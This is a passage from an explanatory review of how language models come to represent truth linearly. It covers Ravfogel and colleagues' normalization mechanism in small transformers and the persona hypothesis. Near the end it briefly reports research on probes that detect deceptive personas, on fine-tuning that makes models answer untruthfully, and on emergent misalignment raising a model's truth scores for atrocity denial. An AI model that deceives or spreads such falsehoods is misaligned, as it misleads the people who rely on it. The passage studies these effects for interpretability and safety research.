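| One of each | 0.0400 | 0.040926 | −0.00132 |
| Both certain-true | 0.9591 | 0.958637 | 0.00067 |

The total saving is about 0.0003 bits. In the four-token model, where the correlation is perfect, tracking truth would save about 0.15 bits at the same truth rate of 97.91%, roughly 500 times as much.

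A small average saving can still affect what a model learns. If a text makes one claim every 20 tokens, 0.0003 bits per claim is 0.000015 bits per token. Learning a fact that comes up once in a million tokens and saves 10 bits each time lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 bits per token, and large models learn many facts at least this rare. So a saving this small does not rule out the hypothesis, but the incentive is much weaker than in the four-token model.

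The calculation also uses only one earlier claim, whereas evidence about a document accumulates. Suppose that 10% of documents are unreliable and that 30% of their claims are false, compared with 2% in the rest. Each false claim multiplies the odds that a document is unreliable by 0.30/0.02, or 15, while each true claim multiplies them by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. The odds start at 1 to 9. After ten claims, three of them false, the odds are about 36 to 1, and the probability that the next claim is false has risen from 4.8% to about 29%.

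In this example, one earlier claim provides about 0.010 bits of information about the next. Knowing the kind of document for certain provides 0.062 bits, about six times as much. The benefit of tracking truth therefore grows with the length of the document, if the model keeps a running estimate of the document's kind instead of judging each claim separately.

### Do falsehoods cluster on the web?

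Other text may also cluster more than Wikipedia does. In the largest relevant study, *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) estimated the accuracy of websites from 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than two billion pages. Each fact has a simple form, such as "Barack Obama's nationality is American."

No reference work covers all of these facts, so the method estimates whether each fact is correct and how accurate each site is at the same time. A fact is more likely to be correct if accurate sites state it, and a site is more likely to be accurate if its facts are correct. The method scored 5.6 million websites. The most common score was around 0.8, and 52% of sites scored higher than that. All 15 celebrity gossip sites that Dong and colleagues looked up were in the bottom half for accuracy, although 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank,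 which measures popularity through links.

If sites differ this much in accuracy, false claims must cluster by site, and one error is evidence that a site will make others. The highest scores look reasonable, since Dong and colleagues manually checked 100 random sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Part of the remaining spread in scores may come from the method. It assumes that each source has its own accuracy, so it cannot show that errors cluster. Its default starting value is also 0.8, which may explain some of the peak there. The extraction software also introduces far more errors than the pages contain. The method tries to separate the two kinds of error, but some sites may still have low scores because the software misread them.

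The best evidence for clustering across topics comes from conspiracy texts. *Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews* (Miani, Hills and Bangerter, 2022) compared them with other texts about the same events. The conspiracy texts covered a wider mix of topics, were more interconnected and were more similar to one another. The texts came from *LOCO*, a collection of 23,937 documents from 58 conspiracy sites and 72,806 from 92 mainstream ones.

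This fits psychological research on conspiracy beliefs. According to *Still very much dead and alive*, one of the field's most reliable findings is that belief in one conspiracy theory predicts belief in others, even when the theories are unrelated or contradict each other. *The conspiracy theorist 'worldview' and the language of their argument* (2022) reports that people who hold several such beliefs also use one as evidence for another, which would put different falsehoods in the same document. Ravfogel and colleagues' example of the moon landing and the flat Earth is therefore realistic, and a model predicting such texts would benefit from a signal that applies to many topics.

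However, *LOCO* classifies documents by the site they come from, not by checking each claim. A conspiracy text may consist mostly of true statements about names, dates and places, with a few false ones. Other kinds of text work against the hypothesis. A fact-check puts a false claim right next to its correction, so a model should predict a true claim after the false one.

Style is a more serious problem for this view, because it may reveal an unreliable source before the model has processed any claims. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) matched the sites in an open copy of GPT-2's training data against ratings of how factual news sites are. The data included unreliable sites, and a much higher proportion of their content was toxic than that of reliable sites. A model could learn to predict falsehoods after abusive language using only the style of such sites, without representing whether, for example,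 the moon landing happened.

Checking claims helps prediction most when the source and style leave reliability uncertain, which may be common. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) sorts 4,076 news sites by factual reliability, mostly using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and classes 1,012 of them, about a quarter, as mixed. On such a site, a false claim early in an article may predict further false claims better than any feature of the writing style. These studies do not separate the contribution of truth from that of style. Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial texts separate them because the texts have no style. A model trained on them can gain this predictive benefit only by checking the first attribute against what it has memorized.

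## A small transformer in which a truth direction forms

Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer can make this check, and they worked out how. Their simplest model leaves out most of what a language model contains, so a reader can follow every step from reading "Paris" to predicting the next attribute.

### How the model stores facts

The simplest model has a vocabulary of 20 subjects and 20 attributes, and trains on four-token texts with a truth rate of 0.8. Its hidden states have 83 numbers, each with a fixed meaning. Forty are input coordinates, one for each token the model can read, and 40 are output coordinates, one for each token it can predict. The other three mark the token's position. If "Paris" is the second token, its hidden state starts with a 1 in the input coordinate for "Paris", a 1 in the coordinate for the second position, and 0 everywhere else. The output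 step uses only the output coordinates, so the score for "British" is the number in the output coordinate for that token.

A transformer uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. It multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix and takes a weighted average of the results. In this model the weights are equal, so the second token receives the plain average of its own result and the first token's. The model adds this average to the current token's vector, and layer normalization divides the sum by its length. Finally, the model multiplies the output scores by √83, about 9.1, before the softmax, because otherwise no score could exceed 1. Training changes only the value matrix, which starts at zero.

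For each subject, the trained value matrix adds to the output coordinate of the correct attribute and subtracts from the subject's own input coordinate. For each attribute, it adds to the input coordinate of the attribute's subject and subtracts from the attribute's own output coordinate. The matrix therefore stores each fact in both directions, from France to Paris and from Paris to France, and subtracts the tokens that the model has just read.

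The table shows the contributions when every storage coefficient is 1. "France" stands for the whole phrase "The capital city of France", and "Japan" for the corresponding phrase.

| Contribution | Input: France | Input: Japan | Output: Paris | Output: Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "France" | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| From "Paris" | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| From "Tokyo" | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| "France" and "Paris" together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
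| "France" and "Tokyo" together | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The two halves of a true pair cancel, while a false pair leaves four numbers that don't cancel. The value matrix also has entries for the three positions. When the next token is an attribute, these entries raise the scores of all attributes and lower those of all subjects, and they do the reverse when it is a subject. Since these entries are the same for true and false texts, we assume in the examples below that they cancel.

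### From length to direction

At the attribute token, the model adds half of the combined contribution to the token's own vector. After "France", "Paris", the contribution is zero, so the hidden state contains only its two original 1s, one for the token and one for the position, and its squared length is 1 + 1 = 2. After "France", "Tokyo", the state also contains four numbers of size ½, so its squared length is 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3.

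Before normalization, the two states differ in length, but both have a position coordinate of 1. Normalization divides the true pair's state by √2 and the false pair's by √3, so the position coordinate becomes about 0.71 for the true pair and 0.58 for the false one. Every other true and false pair gives the same two values, so a linear probe that uses only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies them all correctly. Any component that is the same in every text could be used instead, because dividing a constant by the state's length gives a measure of that length.

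The squared lengths in the paper's proof appear to omit the factor of one half that comes from averaging, which would give 6 instead of 3 for the false pair. Restoring the factor reduces the distance between the best threshold and either group from about 0.15 to 0.065, but the groups are still separable.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for this structure with normalization, a linear probe at the attribute token can separate true from false pairs whenever the storage coefficients are positive. No linear probe can do this without normalization, whatever the coefficients are.

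The second result holds because, before normalization, the hidden state at the attribute token is the sum of a part that depends only on the subject and a part that depends only on the attribute. The true pairs France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo contain the same two subjects and two attributes as the false pairs France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris, so the two sets have the same average hidden state. A linear probe therefore gives both sets the same average score, so it cannot score both true pairs above its threshold and both false pairs below it.

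This resembles the case of a disc surrounded by a ring. Normalization makes the information linear. The information has to be usable one token later, when the model predicts the second attribute.

### How the model becomes less confident

Suppose the next subject is "Churchill's nationality", whose correct attribute is "British". The model now averages three contributions, so we use storage coefficients of 3 to keep the values whole numbers. After "France", "Paris", the state has a 1 in its position coordinate and a 1 in the output coordinate for "British", and everything else cancels. After "France", "Tokyo", the state also contains the residue of the false pair, which includes a 1 in the output coordinate for "Paris". The state's squared length is 2 after the true pair and 6 after the false pair.

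In the true text, the score for "British" is 9.1/√2, or about 6.4, and every other token scores 0. Softmax over the 40 possible tokens gives "British" a probability of about 0.94. In the false text, "British" and "Paris" both score 9.1/√6, or about 3.7, and each gets a probability of about 0.35.

The drop from 0.94 to 0.35 has two causes. The wrong attribute "Tokyo" does not cancel the score "France" gave "Paris", so "Paris" now scores as high as "British". If that were the only change, each would have a probability of about 0.49. The residue also makes the state longer, so normalization lowers both scores and the other tokens gain probability. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call sharpening. After a true pair, the correct second attribute scores higher than every other token. After a false pair, it only ties with the correct attribute of the first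 subject.

In a false text, the best possible prediction gives each of the 20 attributes a probability of 0.05. The mechanism makes the model less confident after a falsehood, but it still gives "British" and "Paris" too high a probability.

Larger models also control their confidence through normalization. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies last-layer neurons that write mostly to directions with little direct effect on the output scores. These neurons make the hidden state longer, so normalization scales down all the scores together. The probabilities become more even, but the top prediction rarely changes. This improves performance when the prediction is wrong and worsens it when the prediction is right.

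*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests the same mechanism by comparing GPT-2 Medium with versions that run without normalization. Disabling the three strongest such neurons in the ordinary model lowers the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by more than 3%, but changes the loss by only 0.1%. In the versions without normalization, disabling the same neurons has almost no effect on the loss. These results support the sharpening half of the one-layer model's mechanism, but they don't show that normalization also creates a truth direction or that false statements activate these neurons.

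### Why training produces the cancellation

This model learns that France goes with Paris because doing so lowers the loss. Less obviously, normalization also leads it to learn to subtract the tokens it has read and to store the fact in reverse.

Because normalization fixes the total length, the model can increase one coordinate by shrinking the others. For example, if the hidden state at "France" has a 1 in its own input coordinate and a 1 in the output coordinate for "Paris", then "Paris" scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, after normalization. If the value matrix subtracts 0.5 from the input coordinate, the score rises to 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. Gradient descent therefore trains the value matrix to subtract from the subject's input coordinate.

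The same pressure applies when the model predicts the second attribute. The contribution from "France" is still in the average and leaves less length for "British". In true texts, "France" always comes with "Paris", so the model can remove this contribution by giving "Paris" the opposite one. It learns to add to the input coordinate for "France" and subtract from the output coordinate for "Paris", which completes the cancellation.

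Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large steps of gradient descent are enough to produce this structure in a version of the model without positions. Two of the steps improve the prediction of the first attribute, and the other improves the prediction of the second. The remaining errors become negligible as the number of facts grows. In the simulations, the structure forms in a similar order. The link from subject to attribute appears first, then the subtractions, and then the link from attribute back to subject.

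The proof can ignore false texts because their attributes are random, which spreads their effects thinly over all possible pairs. The theory therefore predicts that a truth direction will form even if every training text is true. In simulations of the simple model trained only on true texts, the direction does form, and the model separates false pairs from true ones.

This explanation differs from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which led to the experiment. In the simple model, the direction is a side effect of removing leftovers from true texts, and any benefit in false texts is incidental.

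### When the whole model can learn

The simple model has to average over all the tokens because its attention weights are fixed. In a second set of experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every parameter, including the attention weights and the token vectors. These models have one to three layers, each with a single attention head followed by normalization. The main version has one layer, hidden states of 256 numbers, and 512 subjects and attributes. They trained it on 50,000 batches of 128 texts, 99% of them true.

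To measure how well truth is encoded, they fitted linear probes on equal numbers of true and false texts throughout training and averaged the results over five runs. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a probe gives a random true text a higher score than a random false one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

In the first of two training phases, the model memorizes the facts, and within about 1,000 batches it predicts the correct attribute in more than 99% of true texts. By then, each fact has appeared about 500 times. The model also gives the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 in false texts, so it does not yet use the stored facts to recognize a false pair, although they are sufficient to do so.

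The second phase begins abruptly around 7,500 batches into training, after nearly a million texts. The hidden states at the second subject become linearly separable by truth, and at roughly the same time, the model lowers the probability of the correct second attribute in false texts.

The model memorizes the facts before it learns to recognize false texts, partly because it cannot recognize a wrong attribute until it has learned the right one. The size of the reduction in loss may also matter. Guessing among 512 attributes gives a loss of 9 bits, and memorizing the facts lowers it by about 8.8 bits for each attribute. At a truth rate of 0.99, recognizing false texts lowers the loss at the second attribute by an average of only 0.08 bits. The delay also grows with the truth rate, as we would expect if rarer falsehoods provide a weaker training signal. The truth direction still forms when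 only one text in a thousand is false.

Contrary to the theory, however, no direction forms when every text is true. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that attention is responsible. In a true text, the first pair does not help predict the second attribute, and what is left over from the first subject makes the correct attribute less likely. Ravfogel and colleagues show that, starting from equal weights, gradient descent on true texts shifts attention towards the second subject. The model then ignores the first pair instead of learning to cancel it. A few false texts might prevent this by making the first pair informative, but the researchers say their analysis does not explain why the direction forms when some texts are false.

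The fully trained model therefore supports the co-occurrence hypothesis better than the theory does, since it needs at least some false texts to form a truth direction. But each training text has either two true attributes or two random ones. To isolate the effect of co-occurrence, the experiments would also need a training set with the same number of false attributes scattered independently. None of the experiments uses a correlation as weak as the one in the Wikipedia documents.

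### Where the trained model encodes truth

The trained one-layer model appears to use a similar cancellation, although part of the mechanism is stored in a different place. Along the direction in which the token vectors vary most, each subject's vector is roughly the negative of its correct attribute's vector. Attention at the second subject approximately averages the vectors of the first subject and attribute, so they cancel when the pair is true but generally not when it is false. Probes can distinguish true from false after normalization, but before it they do no better than always choosing the more common label.

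In a run with only 32 subjects, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the token vectors at random values and trained the rest of the model. The learned weights closely resembled those of the simple model. When the token vectors were also trained, the pattern partly disappeared, because these vectors can store some of the facts.

The direction also depends on the size of the hidden states and on the token at which the probe reads them. These are the average AUCs at the end of training for one-layer models:

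| Numbers per hidden state | First attribute, 512 subjects | Second subject, 512 subjects | Second subject, 4,096 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

With 32 numbers, no direction forms. With more, truth is easy to read at the second subject but barely readable at the first attribute, where it appeared in the worked example. The simple model encodes truth there because its fixed attention combines the subject and attribute at every later token. A model that learns its attention weights doesn't have to compare the two until it predicts the second attribute.

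One-layer models therefore differ from Llama-2-13B, in which Marks and Tegmark found truth encoded at the end of the statement itself. Models with more layers behave more like Llama-2-13B. In four of five runs with three layers, the attribute token attends to its subject in the first layer and encodes whether the two match, and the second subject copies the result in the next layer. In the fifth run, the model uses the one-layer strategy.

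### Training on sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims, such as what language a person speaks or where they were born. They made false versions by replacing the correct attribute with another from the same relation, such as one birthplace with another. Each training text joined two randomly chosen statements, which were both true in 99% of the texts and both false in the rest.

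These models are closer to ordinary language models. Each layer has two attention heads and a feed-forward network, which transforms every token's vector separately and nonlinearly. As before, the models first memorize the facts, then a linear encoding of truth appears and their predictions in false texts become less confident. For the relation between people and their workplaces, a probe of the final layer separates true from false almost perfectly by the end of training. Memorization takes about the same time for different relations and model sizes, but the loss of confidence in false texts comes much sooner in some runs than in others. In the one-layer model, the probe's accuracy rises early, dips and rises again, so the phases are less distinct than in the artificial texts.

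Each model was trained on only one relation, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave generalization between relations to future work. These experiments therefore cannot explain why a probe fitted on number comparisons works on Spanish words.

The mechanism suggests a possible explanation. In the simple model, different facts cancel in different coordinates, but every true pair is shorter than every false one, so a probe can classify all facts by the same position coordinate. The same could hold across relations, even if the model stores some of them weakly. With storage coefficients of 0.5 instead of 1, a false pair would have a squared length of 2.25 and a position coordinate of about 0.67, closer to the 0.71 of a true pair but still below it. The same direction would therefore still separate true pairs from false ones, though weakly stored facts would be harder to classify.

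The simple model treats "The capital city of France" as one token, so each subject has exactly one attribute. A real language model would have a harder task because it reads "France" as a separate word with several attributes, such as Paris for its capital and the euro for its currency. It has to identify which relation the sentence is about and retrieve the matching attribute before it can compare that attribute with the one in the text.

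The mechanism would also misclassify negated statements. It detects whether a subject and an attribute belong together, so on its own it would classify "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" as false, because Chicago and Canada do not match. The probe that Poulis and colleagues fitted on plain city statements makes the same mistake in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This would happen if early layers detected mismatches and later layers corrected for negation, but the one-layer model has no such correction.

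### Does normalization do this in large models?

Ravfogel and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on web text, and found no evidence that normalization creates the separation between true and false statements there. In the one-layer model, truth first becomes readable immediately after normalization, whereas in Pythia-6.9B it becomes gradually more readable over many layers. Memorization and separation also overlap more during Pythia-6.9B's training than during the small model's. They therefore present their mechanism as one possible way for a truth direction to form and expect large models to use additional or different mechanisms.

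The negative result is less surprising because the simple model has fixed attention and no feed-forward networks. Normalization is its only nonlinear step between the input pair and the next-token scores, so nothing else in it could make truth linearly readable. Pythia-6.9B has a feed-forward network in every layer, and any of these could detect a mismatch.

Another difference is that the small model normalizes the hidden state itself, while in Pythia and Llama models each layer normalizes a copy before using it, and the residual stream keeps its original length. A probe of the residual stream would therefore detect a separation that arises in the normalized copy only if a later step wrote it back to the stream.

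The argument about averages also applies to large models, because it does not depend on the details of the one-layer model. If a hidden state is the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the attribute, no linear probe can tell whether the two belong together. A model with a truth direction must therefore have combined them nonlinearly earlier, through normalization, attention or a feed-forward network.

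## The view that models track truthful and untruthful speakers

Unlike the texts that Ravfogel and colleagues generated, real texts have authors, and a false claim is evidence about the person or organization that wrote it. According to the persona hypothesis, models group the sources of text into truthful and untruthful kinds and represent which kind is speaking. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed this hypothesis in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* to explain how a model trained on text with plenty of both truth and falsehood could tell them apart.

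Suppose a myth about vaccines appears online more often than its correction. A model that only tracks how often each claim appears will repeat the myth. If the model also represents what kind of source a text comes from, it can predict the myth on a conspiracy site and the correction on a health agency's site. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their truth co-occurrence hypothesis as a simple way to quantify this idea without using any cues from style.

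### From authors to personas

The hypothesis builds on *Language Models as Agent Models*, in which Andreas (2022) argues that a model trained to predict text will sometimes infer what the author believes and wants, because this affects what the author writes next. For example, few authors believe that rutabagas are sentient, but once a text claims they are, good predictions depend on what else such an author would believe.

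Andreas demonstrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, but not the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles, and a linear probe of its hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

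This may be as accurate as any classifier could be. If each proposition is one token and A and B are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything picks all five propositions from the same set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. The best guess is then that the author believes only that set. Since a third of the authors believe everything, even the best possible classifier would misclassify 1 article in 48, or about 2%.

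The network also used this information when generating text. When Andreas started it from the average hidden state of articles by A-type authors, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

However, the network doesn't need a concept of truth, since neither A nor B is the truth. Andreas notes that a model trained on authors who disagree represents only the beliefs of the authors it is imitating, and that we should not expect the model as a whole to have beliefs. For a truth direction to form, something has to connect the authors who are right about different subjects.

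Joshi and colleagues group authors into personas, which are sets of authors with something in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. No source is right about everything, but if reliable medical sites and reliable astronomy sites resemble each other, a model can represent what they share and use it for both subjects. This would explain why one direction works for many topics. Joshi and colleagues also predict that models can learn such a representation only if truthful authors have common features in the training text.

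### Experiments on Alpaca

Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas had already cited it as evidence that models imitate authors. Lin and colleagues, who created the questions, gave models a prompt containing truthful answers to unrelated questions, attributed to a careful "Professor Smith". The share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58%. A prompt containing conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%.

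Joshi and colleagues tested whether a model infers a persona from the question itself. They gave the questions to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and recorded its hidden states before it answered. They used an automatic grader to label each answer as truthful or untruthful, then trained linear probes to predict the label from those hidden states.

The probe's F1 score peaked at about 65%, at layer 17. The score was no better than guessing on the fixed instruction before the question, and it rose over the course of the question. Probing the end of the finished answer worked only slightly better than probing the question, so much of what the probe could detect about the answer's truthfulness was already present before the model started to write.

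But the signal is weak. Joshi and colleagues report a best accuracy of about 70%. Alpaca answered 39% of their test questions truthfully, so if that rate holds for the whole dataset, always predicting "untruthful" would be right 61% of the time.

The probe may also be detecting a kind of question instead of a kind of speaker. "Why are people with blood type A so anxious?" presupposes something false. If a model has learned to recognize such leading questions, a probe could use that to predict a wrong answer even if the model represents no persona. Joshi and colleagues agree that the signal probably comes from the question's style or its false presuppositions. To check whether the probe simply detects the topic, they tested the six largest categories separately, and it beat chance in all but one. But questions within a category still differ in how misleading they are, so the probe could still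 be detecting misleading questions.

The fine-tuning experiments provide stronger evidence, because they change the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, with either truthful or untruthful answers, and tested it on the other 164. They also tested it on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BIG-bench, after removing those that resembled TruthfulQA. As controls, they fine-tuned Alpaca on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. Joshi and colleagues were themselves the human graders. The percentages of truthful answers follow.

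| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | BIG-bench, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Training a model on truthful answers nearly doubled the share of truthful answers it gave to questions on other subjects, and training it on untruthful answers reduced that share to almost zero. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model can't learn anything about the climate from a fact about blood types, so the training must have changed which persona the model adopts. Truthfulness also improved when they left whole categories, such as misconceptions, out of the training set. Fine-tuning on 20% of the data worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%, which makes sense if the model already has a truthful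 persona and only needs to switch to it.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to deny whatever a question suggests. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions and that "no" is often the correct answer. Their examples of unrelated facts are both denials: blood type has no influence on personality, and a single day's weather does not reflect the climate. A model that had learned to deny would do well on both without any representation of truth. Leaving out a category doesn't rule out this explanation if denial also works in the other categories.

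The controls show that practice at answering questions isn't enough to cause the improvement, but they don't test for a habit of denial. Training on TriviaQA lowered the automatic score from 39% to 24%, although its answers are correct. If training on correct answers were enough to bring out a truthful persona, the score should have risen. Joshi and colleagues reply that TriviaQA questions have no common false answers online, so answering them correctly is weak evidence that the speaker is truthful. This is a reasonable reply, but the habit explanation also predicts the result, since TriviaQA trains a model to answer directly instead of challenging the question.

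On BIG-bench, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only 5 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 11 points on each score. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it by 23 points, which is too much to be chance. So there is good evidence that a tendency to give false answers spreads to new questions, and much weaker evidence that truthfulness does. Testing the truthful model on questions whose popular answer is correct would help show whether it learned to be truthful or just to reject popular answers.

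### Arithmetic with invented speakers

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial equations to test whether the training text needs to contain groups of truthful authors. Each equation has a token for the speaker, two numbers joined by an invented operator, and an answer. Every operator has two readings, and Joshi and colleagues chose at random which one to call true. In one experiment, both readings add the two numbers and a constant, but the constants differ. If the constants are 12 and 45, for example, the answer for 20 and 30 is 62 on one reading and 95 on the other. Truthful speakers use the true reading at least 80% of the time, and untruthful speakers use it at most 20%.

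One experiment compared two kinds of training data, each with four speakers and 8 to 20 operators. In data with a truthful persona, two speakers are truthful on every operator and the other two are untruthful on every operator. In data without one, each speaker is truthful on a different set of operators. The experiment then tested whether a linear probe at the equals sign could predict if the model's answer would be truthful, using operators that weren't in the probe's training set. The probe scored higher and its results varied less when the data contained a truthful persona.

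The design makes this difference hard to avoid. When two speakers are truthful on everything, knowing who is speaking is enough to predict whether an answer will be truthful, even on an operator that is new to the probe, but this doesn't work when speakers are truthful on different operators. The probe could therefore succeed by identifying the speaker, as Andreas's probe did. The probe is also given only unfinished equations, so its success doesn't show that the model can recognize a completed equation as false.

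A further experiment tests how the model handles an operator that a particular speaker never used in training. Of the seven speakers, three use all four operators in the training data, and the rest never use the fourth. In the data with a truthful persona, two of the three speakers who use all four operators are always truthful and the third is always untruthful.

Joshi and colleagues then had the model complete equations with the last operator for the speakers who had never used it. The model favoured the true reading for speakers who had been truthful on the other operators and the false reading for those who had been untruthful. Over ten repetitions with different operator definitions, these results varied much less than those for speakers with mixed records.

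Without a truthful persona in the data, this pattern disappeared. The model even favoured the false reading for the speaker with the most truthful record, because the most similar fully observed speaker used the false reading of the last operator. This is good evidence that a model can infer a speaker's reliability on a new subject from their reliability on others, provided that reliability is correlated across subjects in the training data.

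But the choice of which readings to call true is arbitrary. The equations would be just as consistent if Joshi and colleagues swapped the labels. The model has learned that speakers form groups, but the experiment can't show why a model would treat one group as right. Joshi and colleagues mention other differences from real text. In the experiment, the equations name the speaker, the two readings are about equally hard to compute, and truthful speakers agree on nearly everything.

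They also used this model to study how a persona affects an answer. The model could identify the persona and then compute the matching answer, or it could compute both answers and then select one. To find out, they trained one linear probe to predict the true answer from the last layer's hidden state at the equals sign, and another to predict the false answer. As a control, they trained similar probes to predict the answers for an unrelated operator.

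For the untruthful speaker, the probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96%, compared with 48% and 25% for the corresponding controls. For the truthful speaker, they recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and picks one according to the persona. If large models do the same, this could explain why a little fine-tuning has such a large effect, since it would only have to change which answer the model picks.

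However, even truthful speakers in the training data sometimes use the false reading. The best prediction therefore gives both answers some probability, so the last hidden state has to contain information about both. If every speaker were completely consistent, the model might compute only one answer.

### From speakers to single statements

The Alpaca and arithmetic probes predict whether an answer will be truthful before the model gives it, while Marks and Tegmark's probes classify statements that are already complete. For the persona hypothesis to explain Marks and Tegmark's results, the hidden state at the end of "The city of Chicago is in Canada." would have to represent an untruthful speaker.

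Because the true and false statements use the same template, style can't explain why the model separates them. The only sign that the speaker is unreliable is the false claim itself, so the model has to detect that the claim is false before it can infer anything about the speaker. The persona hypothesis can explain why a model would store the result in a form that works for many topics, but it doesn't explain how the model detects false claims.

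Ravfogel and colleagues associate personas with wording, such as the formal style of Wikipedia or the casual style of social media, and argue that with enough training, models also learn a more abstract representation of truth that doesn't depend on wording. Joshi and colleagues' definition of a persona is broad enough to include both, because agreement on facts can also define a persona. They say it could even cover a model that learned from the labels on fact-checking websites. This breadth makes their hypothesis harder to refute. They concede that their experiments show only that some features, possibly spurious, group truthful sources together.

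The kinds of falsehood differ too. Joshi and colleagues define untruthful text as plausible misinformation, which they distinguish from blatant errors. Few sources claim that Chicago is in Canada or that "silla" means "neighbor", and there is no obvious reason to expect those that do to spread myths about vaccines as well. The hypothesis covers blatant errors only if models treat them and common misconceptions as signs of the same kind of speaker.

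The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the representation is linear. Truthful sources could form a disc, with conspiracy sites, gossip sites and satire in a ring around it, and no linear probe could separate the two groups. In practice, models often do represent properties of authors linearly. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. A single number in that network predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. But something other than the hypothesis, such as the argument about the output step, has to explain why these representations are linear.

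### Persona directions in recent models

Alpaca had already been trained to follow instructions, so Joshi and colleagues' results do not show whether personas form during pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They had each checkpoint continue descriptions of a character who either had or lacked a trait, such as being evil, and took the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets of continuations.

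The resulting difference-in-means directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished model's hidden states still made its answers show more of the trait. Pretraining therefore produces linear representations of some personas very early. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters, not truthful ones, and the traits developed at different rates. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining, so we can't infer from the other traits when a truthful persona would form.

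Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, studied personas more closely related to truthfulness. They told Llama 3.2-3B to play honest characters, such as a fact checker and a whistleblower, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator. They averaged each character's hidden states over its answers and applied principal component analysis to the averages. The leading component separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the model's default persona fell near the honest group.

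That isn't surprising, since Mahadik and Skapars chose the characters to form two opposed groups. More usefully, the same directions helped to detect deception in five other datasets. Probes restricted to the top three components usually transferred better between datasets than probes that used the whole hidden state. Different kinds of deception therefore seem to share something related to personas, at least in the two small models tested.

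However, an honest speaker can produce text that is untruthful by Joshi and colleagues' definition, for example by repeating a myth they sincerely believe.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested sincere but mistaken speakers by having Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They measured how the role-play changed the outputs of truth probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements. The most informative claims are false today but were widely accepted in the character's time, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". If the truth direction encoded what the current speaker believes, the probes should score this claim as true when the model plays Darwin.

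Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning the model to play the characters raised the scores of the outdated claims by only 0.05, to 0.43, although the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. True claims that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended the outdated claims only 14% of the time, and often withdrew them while staying in character.

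A direction that separates false claims a character would accept from false claims they would reject was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model therefore seems to represent what the character would say separately from what is true. This is evidence against the simplest reading of Andreas's account, on which a model represents only the beliefs of the authors it imitates. Truthful and untruthful sources may still have shaped the truth direction during pretraining.

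Other ways of changing the persona have larger effects. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Gemma-3-27B plays a lying character, the gap between a probe's scores for true and false statements collapses or reverses. The effects are smaller in a Qwen model. But the probe measures the model's preferences, so the change may only reflect a lying character's preference for false statements.

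Sturgeon and colleagues also found a larger change in models with emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that develops after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores of false statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible rose by 0.28. More elaborate character training, which included training the model on descriptions of itself as the character, raised the scores of outdated claims by 0.12.

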